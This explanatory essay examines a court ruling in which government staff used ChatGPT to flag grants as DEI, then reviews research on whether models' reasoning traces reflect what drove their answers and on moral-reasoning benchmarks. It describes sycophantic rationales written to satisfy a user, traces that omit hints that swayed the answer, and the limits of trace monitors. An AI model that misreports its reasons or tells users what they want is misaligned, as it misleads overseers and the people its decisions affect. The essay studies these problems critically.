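| The prompt | Fox looked for any link to DEI and asked nothing about scholarly merit |
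| ChatGPT's replies, stored beside the grant descriptions | The model had only a short description to work from, and some replies identified no link to DEI |
| The spreadsheets | How the replies joined the staff ratings, and which grants DOGE added at the end |
| Emails | McDonald tried to save some grants and treated the decision as DOGE's |
| Testimony | Who sent the letters, and how little McDonald knew about the criteria |

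The prompt hurt the government's case more than any single reply did. McMahon called its question a "purely ideological filter" whose only purpose was to find viewpoints the government disliked, a conclusion she could have reached without reading ChatGPT's answers. If Fox had saved the "DEI Rationale" column but deleted the prompts, the court's record would have been much less revealing.

McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon didn't believe him, partly because McDonald could not explain the choices. For example, he had no idea why DOGE kept a grant to add 200 entries on the Revolutionary era to an encyclopedia of Virginia while cancelling others. A court could similarly ask a housing officer why B came first. An officer who could answer only by reading out the model's four steps would have a weak claim to have made the decision.

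Others may not be able to obtain evidence the way the grant holders did. The government argued that the court should look only at the administrative record. McMahon answered that this was primarily a First Amendment case, in which demanding documents and questioning witnesses is entirely appropriate. Someone like A, who might only be able to complain that the official reasons were bad, would have a harder time getting permission to question officials.

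The December ruling could help A anyway. It defined the administrative record as everything the decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly", and McMahon treated DOGE's material as part of it. On that approach, an agency whose officials rely on a model's output should expect to disclose the output and probably the prompt. Both could belong in the record even if they explained the decision poorly.

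### Was it "ChatGPT's doing"?

The government's lawyers argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT, not the government. The argument failed, and McMahon held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment. Her opinion treats ChatGPT as a tool the government used. For instance, she writes that "the Government, using ChatGPT, classified as DEI" a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust.

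The judge also found that the grant terminations violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reported her finding that DOGE "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics.

Going by this ruling, a public body cannot expect to escape responsibility by blaming its software. If the city's model ranked A lower because of a postcode, the city would still be responsible for the ranking. But Fox told ChatGPT what to look for, which made the government's purpose easy to prove. Nobody at the city asked the housing model to consider districts, so A would find it much harder to prove that the city meant to discriminate.

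McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT had given Fox the answers he wanted, because so many of its replies lacked reasoning. She thought it would "hardly be surprising" if the model had inferred from DOGE's repeated requests that DOGE was looking for grounds to cancel grants, and had then supplied rationales "simply in order to satisfy the user's perceived demand". Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and it is a plausible explanation for the replies.

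But she inferred this from the replies, which have other possible explanations. The words "at all" made the question so broad that almost any project about a people or a culture might qualify, whatever the model inferred about Fox. That wouldn't explain the plastics grant, which has no obvious link to DEI even on the loosest reading. If Fox pasted many descriptions into one conversation, the earlier requests and answers could also have influenced later replies. If he started a new conversation each time, the model would have received only the current request, unless some memory feature carried information over.

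Someone could test these explanations by running the same descriptions in separate conversations, with "at all" removed. They could also ask whether each project was unrelated to DEI. If the model still tended to answer yes, its answers would depend more on the wording of the question than on the content of the grants.

### How far the ruling reaches

McMahon didn't decide whether reasons written by AI can satisfy the APA. The grant holders had made an APA claim, but recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court suggest that ordinary federal courts may not be able to hear such claims about cancelled grants. McMahon left the question open because the grant holders had already won everything they could get on other grounds.

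ChatGPT's replies would probably have failed the APA's test of adequate reasons. A "#DEI" tag on a history of plastics explains very little. But we could infer little about the city's four steps from a ruling on replies this poor, because the four steps discuss both applicants' circumstances and get the facts right. McDonald could see at a glance that some of ChatGPT's rationales made no sense. He might have found it harder to object to a page of fluent argument about each grant, even if that argument had no more to do with why DOGE cancelled the grant.

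DOGE lost on legal authority because Congress had given it no power over NEH's grants, and it would have lost on that point even if Fox had written every rationale himself. If McDonald had used ChatGPT but made the decisions himself, the grant holders could not have argued that DOGE lacked authority. The constitutional problems would have remained, because they came from the reasons for choosing these grants.

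The ruling comes from a trial court, so other judges may disagree with it. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. The appeal could be decided without addressing ChatGPT, because the government also argued that the dispute belongs in the court that hears contract claims against the United States. Meanwhile, NEH's *Award Reinstatement Instructions* explain how holders of grants covered by the judgment can request reinstatement.

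Another American judge had already dealt with official text written by ChatGPT in Chicago Headline Club v. Noem (November 2025), a case about immigration agents' use of force in Chicago. Judge Sara Ellis noted that an agent had given ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, and asked it to write the narrative for a report. She said that writing reports this way further undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports did not match their body camera footage. Her remark was only a footnote, and the appeals court suspended her order against the agents as too broad. Ellis could check the reports against video, and in the grants case McMahon could compare the rationales with the project descriptions and the officials' emails. Neither judge had to find out what had happened inside the model, which is what A would need to know about the postcode.

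## Do a model's stated reasons match what drove its answer?

A model's stated reasons often match what drove its answer, but mismatches are common and hard to spot by reading the trace. Researchers have mostly studied this with exam questions, where they can add something that might sway the answer, test whether it does, and check whether the trace mentions it. In one comparison of twelve models, the share of traces that acknowledged such an influence ranged from 40% to 90%. Other experiments suggest that models settle many easy answers before they write any reasoning, and that the written steps matter more on hard questions. Researchers disagree about whether a trace that omits an influence is false or only incomplete, but either way it would mislead a regulator about what drove the answer.

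### Planting a hint

The most common design is the hint test. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied it to twelve open-weight models, in four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with no hint.
2. The model answers it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example by attributing that option to a Stanford professor.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, the researcher counts the answer as influenced. All other answers drop out.
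4. A grader, usually another language model, reads the trace of each influenced answer and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

If a hint changes 200 answers and 140 of the traces mention it, the disclosure rate is 70%. An auditor would worry about the other 60 traces, which contain reasons for a wrong option but no mention of the hint that led to it.

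The third step matters because a trace can also mention a hint that had no effect. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) notes this problem in its own experiments, which counted mentions in all answers. The models chose the hinted option only 41% to 71% of the time, so some traces that discussed the hint probably belonged to answers it hadn't influenced. Making a model mention hints more often therefore doesn't necessarily make its traces more faithful.

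### How often do traces mention the hint?

Early results suggested that a model's stated reasons can omit what drove its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options.

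In 2025 Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test newer models trained to reason at length. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a long trace discloses what drove the answer.

Young's own study used the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions. Text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and two graders assessed each trace.

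| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a phrase search and a panel of models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
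| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The graders' results differ most on the hint that gives a professor's opinion. The phrase search accepted any trace with suitable wording about an expert's opinion, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. A trace that mentioned the professor's view but argued for the same option on other grounds could pass the phrase search and be rejected by Sonnet. If a supplier told the city that its model was "97% faithful", the city would need to ask what the grader had counted as faithful.

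Scores also depend on the kind of hint. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 84.9% overall, but only 16.7% when the hint was about an answer it had supposedly given earlier. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A good score on one kind of influence is therefore weak evidence about another, and none of these tests used postcodes.

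The same model can score very differently in two studies. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 74.8% of the time in Young's study, almost double the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the grader defined acknowledgment more broadly, and that the company may have updated the model between the studies. Model size explained almost none of the variation between the twelve models.

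Real systems rarely receive a cue as blunt as a professor's opinion. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and then asked for advice. In one scenario, a county board had to vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The information appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, as if the model had looked up the user's email. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

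Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than a mention. The trace had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. All 15 models met this standard less often when the information came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The researchers also calculated how often an answer followed the preference with no such record:

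$$\text{unrecorded influence} = \text{share of answers that follow the cue} \times (1 - \text{share of those whose trace records it})$$

If half of all answers follow the cue and 40% of the traces for those answers record the decision, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the cue with no record of the decision in the trace.

The city's tool resembles the harder conditions, because A's postcode arrives inside an application form and the model would have to infer anything the postcode suggests about income or ethnicity. Telling the model to list its sources might not help much. When Gema and colleagues instructed models to attribute every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer, the gap between user messages and tools narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, it did so mainly because unrecorded influence from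 user messages increased.

### The thinking text and the answer can differ

Most of these rates come from the full trace, and a reader who sees only the final answer learns much less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases where the model followed a hint, searching the thinking text and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. Both contained such words in 32.4% of cases, only the thinking text in 55.4%, only the answer in 0.5%, and neither in 11.8%.

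The split varied widely between models. The hint appeared only in the thinking text in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a word from the list, although 93% of its thinking texts did. Keyword searches miss paraphrases, and a word like "evaluation" can appear in a trace for unrelated reasons, but these flaws don't easily explain such a large difference.

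Customers of the big American providers cannot get the raw thinking text and may have to rely on a rationale in the answer, where the hint was least likely to appear. A regulator with the power to obtain the raw text would have better evidence, but it would still be incomplete, since about one case in eight had no trace of the hint in either the thinking text or the answer.

### Cutting and corrupting the trace

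Researchers can also alter the trace and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' traces short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text. If a model gives the same answer without most of the trace, it probably didn't need the missing steps. Young reports that the results varied substantially from task to task.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) explains that removing steps from a trace tests whether the model needs it, while inserting an error tests whether a wrong trace constrains what the model writes next. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried both on five small models and four tasks in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. Replacing the trace with three dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 model-task combinations. Substituting a trace that contained a planted mistake had more effect. On the task of spotting anachronisms,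 it changed more than half of every model's answers, although the written steps barely improved accuracy on that task overall.

So a model can follow a trace even when it doesn't need one to reach its answer. If the city inserted a sentence about A's long wait into step 3 and the model then ranked A first, the city would know that the model responds to such sentences, but not whether the sentences about B's children had decided the original ranking.

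Barez and colleagues point out a further weakness in both methods. An edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer may change because the text is strange rather than because the step mattered. The answer may also stay the same even though the step mattered, because a model may have several internal routes to it, and if one is blocked another can take over. In their example, a model still answers 12 after "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from a trace about the square root of 144.

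### Is the answer settled before the trace begins?

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Cox and colleagues recorded these just before the model began its reasoning, on questions with two possible answers. They averaged the activations for the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

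$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

They then used $w$ as a probe, checking how closely the activations for new questions lined up with it to predict the answer the model would later give. A probe that scores 0.5 does no better than guessing, and one that scores 1 separates the future yeses and noes perfectly. The scores were above 0.98 for anachronisms and above 0.99 for whether behaviour is socially acceptable, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction.

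Next, the researchers added $w$ to the activations or subtracted it while the model was writing. This often flipped the answer, and the trace often changed to match the new answer. One model, pushed towards calling a sentence about sport plausible, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Random changes of the same size also flipped some answers, but fewer.

In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues found something similar when models decide whether to use a tool. A probe could read the decision from the activations, in some cases before the first word of reasoning. Altering the activations flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the trace often rationalised the new choice. These experiments show that a model can write reasons to fit an answer imposed on it, but they don't measure how often that happens when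 nobody interferes.

Larger models also reach their answers early on easy questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B in three ways. They used a probe, interrupted the model to demand an answer, and asked a second model to read the trace so far and report whether it had reached a conclusion. On questions that mainly test recall, the first two methods predicted the final answer well before the second model could. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe was at least 90% confident from the start and stayed that way. One of these traces, on a question about the phrase "New World Order", went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence didn't change.

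On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's trace and its activations moved towards the answer together. GPT-OSS-120B showed a smaller improvement and still had a noticeable gap between the two. Boppana and colleagues also counted the moments where a trace changes direction, such as going back to correct a step. They found 0.045 per step in the less confident traces and 0.020 in the confident ones, so their abstract goes too far in saying that these moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows a large shift. A visible change of direction is a useful sign of real uncertainty, but it can also appear when the answer is already settled.

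An answer that a probe detects early in the trace may still change. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that the answer a model gave when interrupted changed considerably during the trace and usually became stably correct only near the end. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to act or abstain. For the first three-quarters of the trace, a probe scored 0.64 to 0.68, little better than a reader of the text, and it reached 0.976 only at the end.

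*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also found that models were rarely locked into a wrong answer from the start. This happened in 1% to 3% of responses from ordinary models and 12.4% of responses from one trained to think at length. But when a small model was given a cue suggesting an answer, the share of its answers matching that suggestion rose from 37% to 95%, and most steps of its reasoning trace no longer had much influence on the outcome.

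A model's stated reasons can be true even if it settled on its answer before writing them. A housing officer might see that B has two small children, decide at once, and then write down the children as the reason. If the city's model works this way, its four steps could name the right reason even though writing them didn't change the ranking. An early decision shows only that the model didn't reach its ranking by weighing A's wait against the children's safety in the written steps.

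### Tasks that need written steps

Traces tend to be more informative when a model can't get the answer without them. In experiments by Cox and colleagues, written reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction from 65% to 90%. The probes also did worst on this task, so the model apparently did much of its reasoning in the text.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that models reason mainly in their activations and that the trace gives only a partial view of this reasoning. But Wang makes an exception for systems that force the answer to depend on the written steps, for instance by passing them to a separate program that works out the result. The argumentation software that Prajescu and Confalonieri recommend for legal decisions uses a similar principle.

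The housing tool does both kinds of task. Working out whether an applicant qualifies under a policy with many conditions and exceptions may need written steps, and an auditor could learn a lot from them. Choosing between A and B takes little calculation, so a model might well do it before it writes anything, as the small models did with social acceptability, although this would need to be tested separately for moral questions.

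### Is an omission a falsehood?

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace is not an adequate explanation unless someone verifies it. They want each step to affect the conclusion and the trace to disclose every critical cause, though not every internal computation. They also want the reasoning to be sound, but they apply this requirement less strictly because a model can accurately report bad reasoning.

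Some researchers worry that others rely on reasoning traces without verifying them. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about reasoning traces and found that 21.7% relied on the traces as accounts of what happened inside the model. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied to an earlier version of that paper. They argue that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with false ones. A model computes many things at once, and any readable account must omit most of them. In their own hint tests, three small models scored badly, omitting the hint from at least 80% of traces. Zaman and Srivastava then examined those traces in other ways.

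Zaman and Srivastava tested traces that never mentioned the hint by replacing them with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the traces had contributed to those answers despite leaving out the hint. In another test, they generated many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of a given number would mention the hint. With the professor hint and 16 traces, the chance was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in data tags or formatting, the chance barely rose as the number of traces increased. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase, where it occurs, as a sign that the model's reasoning involved the hint even when a single trace left it out.

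The second result is only slightly reassuring, because if each trace independently had a 13.4% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention 90% of the time. The city has one trace on file for its comparison of A and B. Generating 15 more might give an investigator a useful lead, but A would still have received the first trace.

Their best evidence separates two routes by which a hint can act. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the trace the model writes for it. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint and $c_h$ the trace the model then writes. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

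$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added but the original trace is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the original trace is replaced with the one the hint produced, without adding the hint itself. Suppose the probability is 10% with neither change, 35% with only the hint added, and 40% with only the trace replaced. The direct effect is then 25 percentage points and the indirect effect is 30. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects above zero for all three small models on every task, using traces that didn't mention the hint.

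This is a good answer to the claim that traces are mere decoration, but it is much less reassuring for A. Perhaps A's postcode leads the model to write more about the danger to B's children, and those sentences then lead it to rank B first. Each sentence would be true and would have helped produce the ranking, but if A had a different postcode, the model might have written about A's eleven weeks of waiting instead. A bias can affect which legitimate reasons the model writes about, and someone who checked those reasons one by one would find nothing wrong.

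Zaman and Srivastava also admit that the model they used to detect mentions of the hint performed poorly. Only 36% of the traces it flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of the traces that did. They repeated two of their tests on traces containing none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions. In the 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests may overstate the problem but regard any notable degree of unfaithfulness as dangerous.

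The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues describe some traces as "lossy, not false". For instance, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it partly relied on a rough memorised pattern for numbers of about that size, but its explanation described only the method taught in school. Zaman and Srivastava say they don't claim that all traces are faithful.

The law largely determines which omissions matter to a regulator. Under Regulation B, for example, the refused borrower was entitled to learn about "length of residence", so a trace that left it out would be inadequate whether researchers called it false or incomplete. Hint tests address nearly the same question, because they check whether the trace names a factor that changed the result.

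### Useful for spotting problems, or faithful?

A trace can help someone detect bad behaviour without faithfully describing the model's reasoning, and a faithful trace can still be of little use to the person checking it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of each.

In the first study, a model looked for security flaws in computer code. The researchers found a direction in its activations associated with identifying a flaw. Removing that direction changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random directions changed 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the reasoning in the trace corresponded to something real inside the model. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the trace, the answer and a reference solution,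 but its grades were right only 42% of the time, compared with 53% if it had graded every analysis "correct".

Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. One analysis claimed that a special character would make a program reserve too little memory. The explanation was coherent and the jury accepted it unanimously, but the claim was wrong because every function involved stops reading at that character. A perfectly faithful trace wouldn't have helped, because the error was in the jury's judgment.

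The second study used hints from an authority. A model acting as monitor correctly classified all 22 cases in a test set as influenced by the hint or not. This is no evidence that the traces were faithful, because anyone could have done the same without reading them, by checking whether the final answer matched the hint. Seven attempts to find a specific place in the model where the hint acted all failed.

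Li and colleagues therefore want anyone making a claim about a trace to state what was tested and what was only assumed. In their example of a university auditing a tutoring assistant, the university could, on their evidence, use the monitor to flag answers swayed by authority in similar cases, but could not show students the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer. The city should likewise distinguish between using a trace to help its inspectors find errors and quoting one in a letter to A.

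The trace may add less than people expect, even for finding problems. Gema and colleagues asked a monitor to detect answers tailored to a user's preferences. With the trace, it scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The trace improved its score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and not detectably when the preference came through a tool. A weaker monitor gained slightly more, and it gained in both situations.

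Unfaithful traces are also hard to recognise from the text alone. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, had a language model sort traces into faithful and unfaithful. Its accuracy on traces from a Qwen3 model ranged from 44% to 67% across five sets of questions, where guessing would give 50%. A method that used the activations averaged 75%, but it needs access to the model's internals and traces that people have labelled, which few auditors will have.

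### What an auditor can take from a trace

A trace is most useful when it contains something wrong that the auditor can check independently.

| What the auditor finds | What it suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact, such as the ages of B's children | The model misread or invented something | Correct the fact and rerun the case |
| A forbidden ground, such as ethnicity | The model may have used it | Change only that factor and rerun |
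| Steps that favour A but a ranking that favours B | The written steps don't account for the result | Check the software, then repeat the comparison several times |
| No mention of the postcode | Very little about whether the postcode mattered | Change only the postcode and rerun |

Barez and colleagues describe an error of the third kind. A trace calculates one side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct figure, 13, without comment. A careful reader can see that the stated calculation didn't produce the answer. The first two kinds of finding need more caution, because a model can mention a fact that had no effect on its decision.

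An auditor can infer more from a factor's absence from a trace if the model usually mentions factors of that kind when they affect its answer. Suppose that, before reading the trace, the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the postcode affected the ranking. Suppose also, for simplicity, that traces never mention factors that had no effect. If the model mentions influential factors 70% of the time, a trace that omits the postcode lowers the chance to 23%. If it mentions them 35% of the time, the chance falls only to 39%. If it never mentions postcodes, the chance stays at 50%.

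The first two rates are close to the average and the lowest figure in Young's table, respectively, but they were measured on hints in exam questions. Nobody has measured the rate for postcodes in the city's model. To do so, the city would first have to find cases where changing the postcode changes the ranking, which would already show that the postcode matters.

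## How reliable are stated reasons on moral questions?

Models' moral reasons usually read well, but they are poor evidence of how a model reached its choice. In one study, philosophers wrote equally good arguments for opposite answers to the same dilemmas. In another, retelling a story from a different point of view changed about a quarter of models' verdicts. In the experiment that comes closest to testing faithfulness, a second model read the first model's traces and predicted nearly all of its honest choices but only about half of its deceptive ones.

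Moral questions are harder to audit than exam questions because they often have no agreed answer. If a trace about a triangle ends with the wrong length, a checker knows something went wrong. Nobody has a correct ranking of A and B to compare with the city's. Several arguments can also support the same ranking. The model cited the risk to the children when it put B first, but it could have argued that the place would shelter three people instead of one, or that the city owes a special duty to minors. The auditor can't tell from the ranking which of these arguments the model relied on, if any.

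Three properties of a trace are easy to confuse.

| Property | What it means | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| It reads well | The text covers the relevant considerations and argues sensibly | The four steps weigh A's wait against the children's safety |
| It is consistent | The model treats like cases alike | B still comes first if a social worker fills in the form for B |
| It is faithful | The stated reasons produced the answer | The children decided the ranking, and A's postcode didn't |

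A trace can have the first two properties without the third.

### Good arguments for opposite answers

The most thorough attempt to grade moral reasoning is *MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu and colleagues, which measures how well a trace reads. Some of its 1,000 dilemmas are everyday problems on which a person wants advice. In others, an AI system must act by itself, for example by deciding whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging the reasoning, at least 20 per dilemma, and weighted each from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). For the housing case, an expert might give +3 for noting the health risk to young children, +2 for considering A's longer wait and −3 for recommending something illegal. A grading model checks the trace against each criterion, and the weighted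 results make up the score.

The grader, GPT-OSS-120B, is decent but far from perfect. Measured against human experts' marks, it scored 76% on F1, which penalises both missed criteria and false alarms. GPT-5 scored 77% but cost about 80 times as much to run.

The researchers also tested the criteria on traces written by people. For 30 dilemmas, six experts wrote traces of low, medium and high quality, arguing for a conclusion assigned at random. Five other experts then wrote high-quality traces for the opposite conclusion. The scores separated good traces from bad ones, but the two high-quality groups scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55.

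The benchmark's criteria don't favour one side of a dilemma, but they also don't assess whether the reasoning led to the conclusion, which is a concern for an auditor. They cover whether a trace identifies the considerations, is clearly reasoned and gives helpful, harmless advice. The experts had their conclusions before they started writing, so all of their traces were post hoc rationalisations, and the well-written ones scored well. For closed models, the graded text was often only a provider's summary of the reasoning.

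Scores also depend on how researchers ask the question. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used the same dilemmas but had models write grading criteria, as the human experts had done, instead of analysing the dilemma. Lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the human criteria, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68% to 72%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting those rubrics raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

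This is a good objection to the original scores, but it doesn't show that the models reason well. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86.2% of the human criteria, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro at 83.6%, so listing considerations may be an easy task. The finding does suggest that if the four steps in the city's trace leave out a consideration, the model might still have listed it when asked. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the model has no grasp of it.

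### Switching between ethical theories

Huang and colleagues, who designed the four-step format, used it to study which ethical theory a model draws on at each step. They collected 3,596 traces from GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. For every step, a scoring model divided 100 points among five theories:

- Kantian deontology, which judges actions by duties;
- act utilitarianism, which looks for the best overall consequences;
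- virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do;
- contractualism, which looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject;
- contractarianism, which looks for rules that self-interested people would agree to.

The theory with the most points counts as the dominant one for that step. The drift rate is the share of neighbouring steps whose dominant theories differ:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\text{number of switches}}{\text{number of steps} - 1}$$

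A switch is a change of dominant theory from one step to the next, so a four-step trace can have at most three switches. A trace that goes from duties to character to consequences and then stays with consequences has two of the three possible switches, so its drift is 0.67.

On average, 55% to 58% of consecutive steps switched ethical theory (a drift of 0.554 to 0.577). Only 16% to 18% of traces used one theory throughout. All three models turned to utilitarianism at step 3, perhaps because the instructions for that step ask for multiple perspectives, which encourages comparing harms and benefits.

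These figures overstate how erratic the traces are. An even split would give each theory 20 points, and the dominant theory's median score was 35, so a slight change of emphasis can count as a switch. One trace that Huang and colleagues present as unstable concerns someone who won't fetch chocolate from the pantry because it is Hershey's. Every theory got 20 points at step 2, so the trace has one switch or three, depending on how one breaks the tie.

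Switching between moral theories isn't a fault in itself. When the researchers told six OpenAI models to stick to one theory in the structured format, agreement with the test sets' answers fell from 60.8% to 53.4%. A housing officer who considers need, fairness and the city's duties is doing the job properly, and an auditor shouldn't mark down a trace that includes a similar range of considerations.

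Models may be more likely to change their judgment under challenge when their reasoning drifts. Huang and colleagues challenged each of 40 traces in three ways, with a claim about consequences, an invented expert consensus and an emotional appeal. Models reported changing their judgment in 88% of challenges to drifting traces and 68% of challenges to steady ones. This difference is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test wrongly treats the three challenges to each trace as independent. The high rates in both groups are more worrying than the difference between them. When the challenge cited an invented panel of ethicists from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, models reported changing their judgment 97.5% of the time, although some of these changes were only modifications.

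### Did the switches make sense?

Huang and colleagues also report a "faithfulness" score of about 0.19 for each model. They use the word differently from most researchers. Their scoring model looked at each switch, decided whether it was logically justified and gave a confidence level. For a trace with switches, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} j_t \times \frac{c_t}{100}$$

where $T$ is the set of switches, $j_t$ is 1 for a justified switch and 0 for an unjustified one, and $c_t$ is the confidence from 0 to 100. If a trace has two switches, one justified with a confidence of 80 and one unjustified, it scores 0.40. The researchers concluded from the low averages that most switches lack explicit justification. But when three human annotators answered the same question about a sample, 94.4% of their 90 judgments were that the switch was justified.

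The disagreement is larger than it appears because a trace with no switches automatically scores 1.0. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Traces with no switch | Published average | Part due to the automatic 1.0 | Average for traces with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 213 of 1,199 | 0.188 | 0.178 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 of 1,200 | 0.191 | 0.177 | 0.017 |
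| Qwen2.5-72B | 196 of 1,197 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.025 |

The scoring model rejected almost every switch, while human annotators accepted almost all of them, and it isn't clear who was right. The annotators may have been lenient. In a separate task, they gave both steady and drifting traces average coherence ratings of about 81 out of 100, and 35 of their 90 ratings were exactly 80. The scoring model may have applied an unreasonably strict standard, or a software fault may have recorded some replies as "not justified", although the paper reports that over 99% of evaluations succeeded. The human judgments contradict the model's scores, so they can't be used to validate those scores, and an auditor shouldn't rely on the 0.19 figure.

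Even a reliable version of this score would measure only how coherent the argument is. A trace that appeals to duty four times in a row gets full marks for "faithfulness" even though no one has checked what produced the answer. The researchers did examine activations in the two open-weight models, and could partly identify from them which moral theories a step had used. But they took those activations at the end of each written step, so the result may show only that the activations encode what the model had just written.

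### Lofty language and the choices that go with it

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked whether models' moral language fits their choices. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including a runaway trolley, stolen food and a broken promise. Other models then sorted the answers using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People reason from punishment and self-interest at the lowest two stages, from social expectations and rules at the middle two, and from abstract principles at the highest two.

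Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' answers, while Kasat and colleagues estimate about 20% for people. The models' average stage barely changed between dilemmas, from 5.28 for the stolen food dilemma to 5.61 for the trolley problem. The researchers call this pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has given models the language of mature moral judgment without the development behind it.

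The high scores alone don't support that conclusion. Companies train models to talk about rights and harm, and the same vocabulary counts toward Kohlberg's top stages, a circularity the researchers acknowledge. A moral philosophy lecturer might well score like the models without faking anything. The human comparison is also weak. Its figures are rounded estimates, and according to the paper they draw on the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare and didn't sort their reasons into stages.

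No human checked the automated judges. Three judge models gave average stages between 5.35 and 5.47, but similar averages don't prove that they agreed about individual answers. A judge that put nearly every answer in Stage 5 or 6 would produce uniform stages across dilemmas, although Kasat and colleagues argue that generous judges couldn't explain this uniformity.

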